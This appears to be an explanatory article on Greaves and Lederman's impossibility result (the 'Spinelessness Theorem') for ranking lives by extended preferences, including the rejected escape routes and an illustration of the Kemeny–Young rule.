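Counting only the preferences of actual people helps less than one might expect. It takes just one person who considers education a curse to stop a life with more education from being better than an otherwise similar life with less. The same goes for health, pleasure and achievement. Suppose that only one person in a million dissents from some comparison, and that people's views are independent of each other. In a country of five million, the chance that nobody dissents is 0.999999 raised to the power of five million, or about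 0.7 per cent. (The calculation is an illustration and not from the paper.)

### A theorem about vetoes

A less demanding rule might do better. Arrow's theorem doesn't exclude this possibility, because some of his conditions are too strong for comparisons of well-being. Greaves and Lederman therefore weaken those conditions and ask whether the problem remains.

They drop Arrow's requirement of a complete ranking because, although a legislature may need one, two people's well-being can sometimes be incomparable. They also require transitivity only for "strictly better off than." Arrow's rule had to work for every possible set of rankings, including ones no rational person could have, whereas they require only a reasonably large group of lives, any four of which rational people could rank in any way.

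Equal weight needs qualifying, because it seems reasonable for Agnes's preferences to count for more than Brandon's when we compare two situations Agnes might be in. Greaves and Lederman allow this, provided that Brandon's preferences get the same extra weight when we compare two situations he might be in.

Amartya Sen showed that as long as we keep Independence, it doesn't help to use the strength of people's extended preferences, which their choices among gambles would reveal. Suppose Agnes gives one life 0.9 and another 0.2. Since her scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, any other two numbers in the same order would do just as well. A third life would make the size of the gap meaningful, because we could compare it with another gap. But under Independence we can look at only two lives at a time, so the only thing we learn from the numbers is which life she prefers.

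From these weaker conditions, together with weak Pareto and Independence, Greaves and Lederman prove what they call the Spinelessness Theorem, which says that everybody has a veto over every comparison in the group of lives. If Brandon prefers life *x* to life *y*, then *y* can't be better than *x*, whatever anyone else prefers. The argument about the ten judges suggests why, since it doesn't depend on the final ranking being complete, and the only transitivity it uses is that of "better than".

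### The ways out they reject

Greaves and Lederman argue that limiting a rule to the preferences people actually have doesn't avoid the theorem. One rule would then cover Agnes and Brandon's actual preferences, and a different rule would have applied if they had wanted other things. But we can combine all of these rules into one that takes the preferences people have in each possible world and gives the facts about well-being there. On a preference theory, two worlds with the same preferences must have the same facts about well-being, so the combined rule is consistent. It also covers every set of preferences that people could rationally have. The reasons for accepting the axioms apply to the combined rule too, so the theorem does as well.

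The answer seems right if well-being depends only on preferences. Someone who thinks health is good for people whether or not they want it could exclude some rankings as mistaken, but she has rejected the preference-based theory that the rule was designed for.

We could also give up the transitivity of "better off than" and forbid only circles. Agnes could then be better off than Brandon, and Brandon better off than a third person, Celia, without Agnes being better off than Celia, as long as Celia isn't better off than Agnes. This would still be enough for many practical purposes. For example, any finite set of lives would include at least one life that no other is better than.

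Greaves and Lederman concede that a suitable rule of this kind may exist. Similar impossibility theorems apply to rankings without circles, but they require the rule to treat all options alike. That requirement is inappropriate here if Agnes's preferences may count for more when both situations are hers. Greaves and Lederman still find such a ranking very strange, and they suspect that most people would sooner abandon the preference theory of well-being than accept it.

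### Letting a third life make a difference

This leaves Independence, the condition that Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up. They know of no positive argument for it in this setting. In voting theory, one argument for it is that people can manipulate rules that violate it by misreporting their preferences. That argument does not apply here, because whether Queen Victoria was better off than a slave is not put to a vote and depends on people's actual preferences, not the ones they report.

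Some rules without Independence are still unsuitable. The Borda rule scores a life by its position in each person's extended ranking. But if position is so important, we could simply compare how high Agnes's situation comes in her own ordinary ranking of situations with how high Brandon's comes in his. Nobody would have to form a preference about being anyone else, so the Borda rule makes extended preferences look unnecessary.

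Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet have developed another family of rules without Independence, for dividing up goods. These rules give a special role to the option in which everyone receives an equal share. This makes sense for a fair division, but no option plays a similar role when we compare being Agnes with being Brandon.

Greaves and Lederman think that the Kemeny–Young rule is a more promising place to start. For each possible final ranking, the rule counts the pairs of lives that each person orders differently from that ranking, then adds up these counts over everyone. It chooses the ranking with the lowest total. In the tax case, three rankings tie for the lowest total, 4, so the rule would need a way to handle ties.

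They don't propose to use this rule as it stands. It ignores how strong people's preferences are, and it shows only who is better off, not by how much, which we also need to know to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. They suggest looking for a similar rule that combines utility functions into one. They don't offer such a rule, and they think the programme fails anyway because of other problems with extended preferences.

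An invented example shows a possible drawback of giving up Independence. Nine people have extended preferences about the lives of Agnes, Brandon and Celia. Four rank them Agnes, Brandon, Celia. Three rank them Brandon, Celia, Agnes. Two rank them Celia, Agnes, Brandon. Later, two people from the first group move Brandon's life above Agnes's.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer Agnes's life to Brandon's | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
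| Prefer Brandon's life to Celia's | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Prefer Celia's life to Agnes's | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Kemeny–Young ranking | Agnes, Brandon, Celia | Brandon, Celia, Agnes |
| Unanimity Rule | All incomparable | All incomparable |

Before the change, the majority preferences form a cycle, and the rule breaks it by dropping the narrowest majority, the five to four in favour of Celia over Agnes. Agnes therefore counts as better off than Celia. After the change there is no cycle, and Celia counts as better off than Agnes. Nobody has changed their mind about which of those two lives is better, and neither life need have changed. If taxes depend on who is better off, Celia now owes more than Agnes because two people have come to rate Brandon's life more highly.
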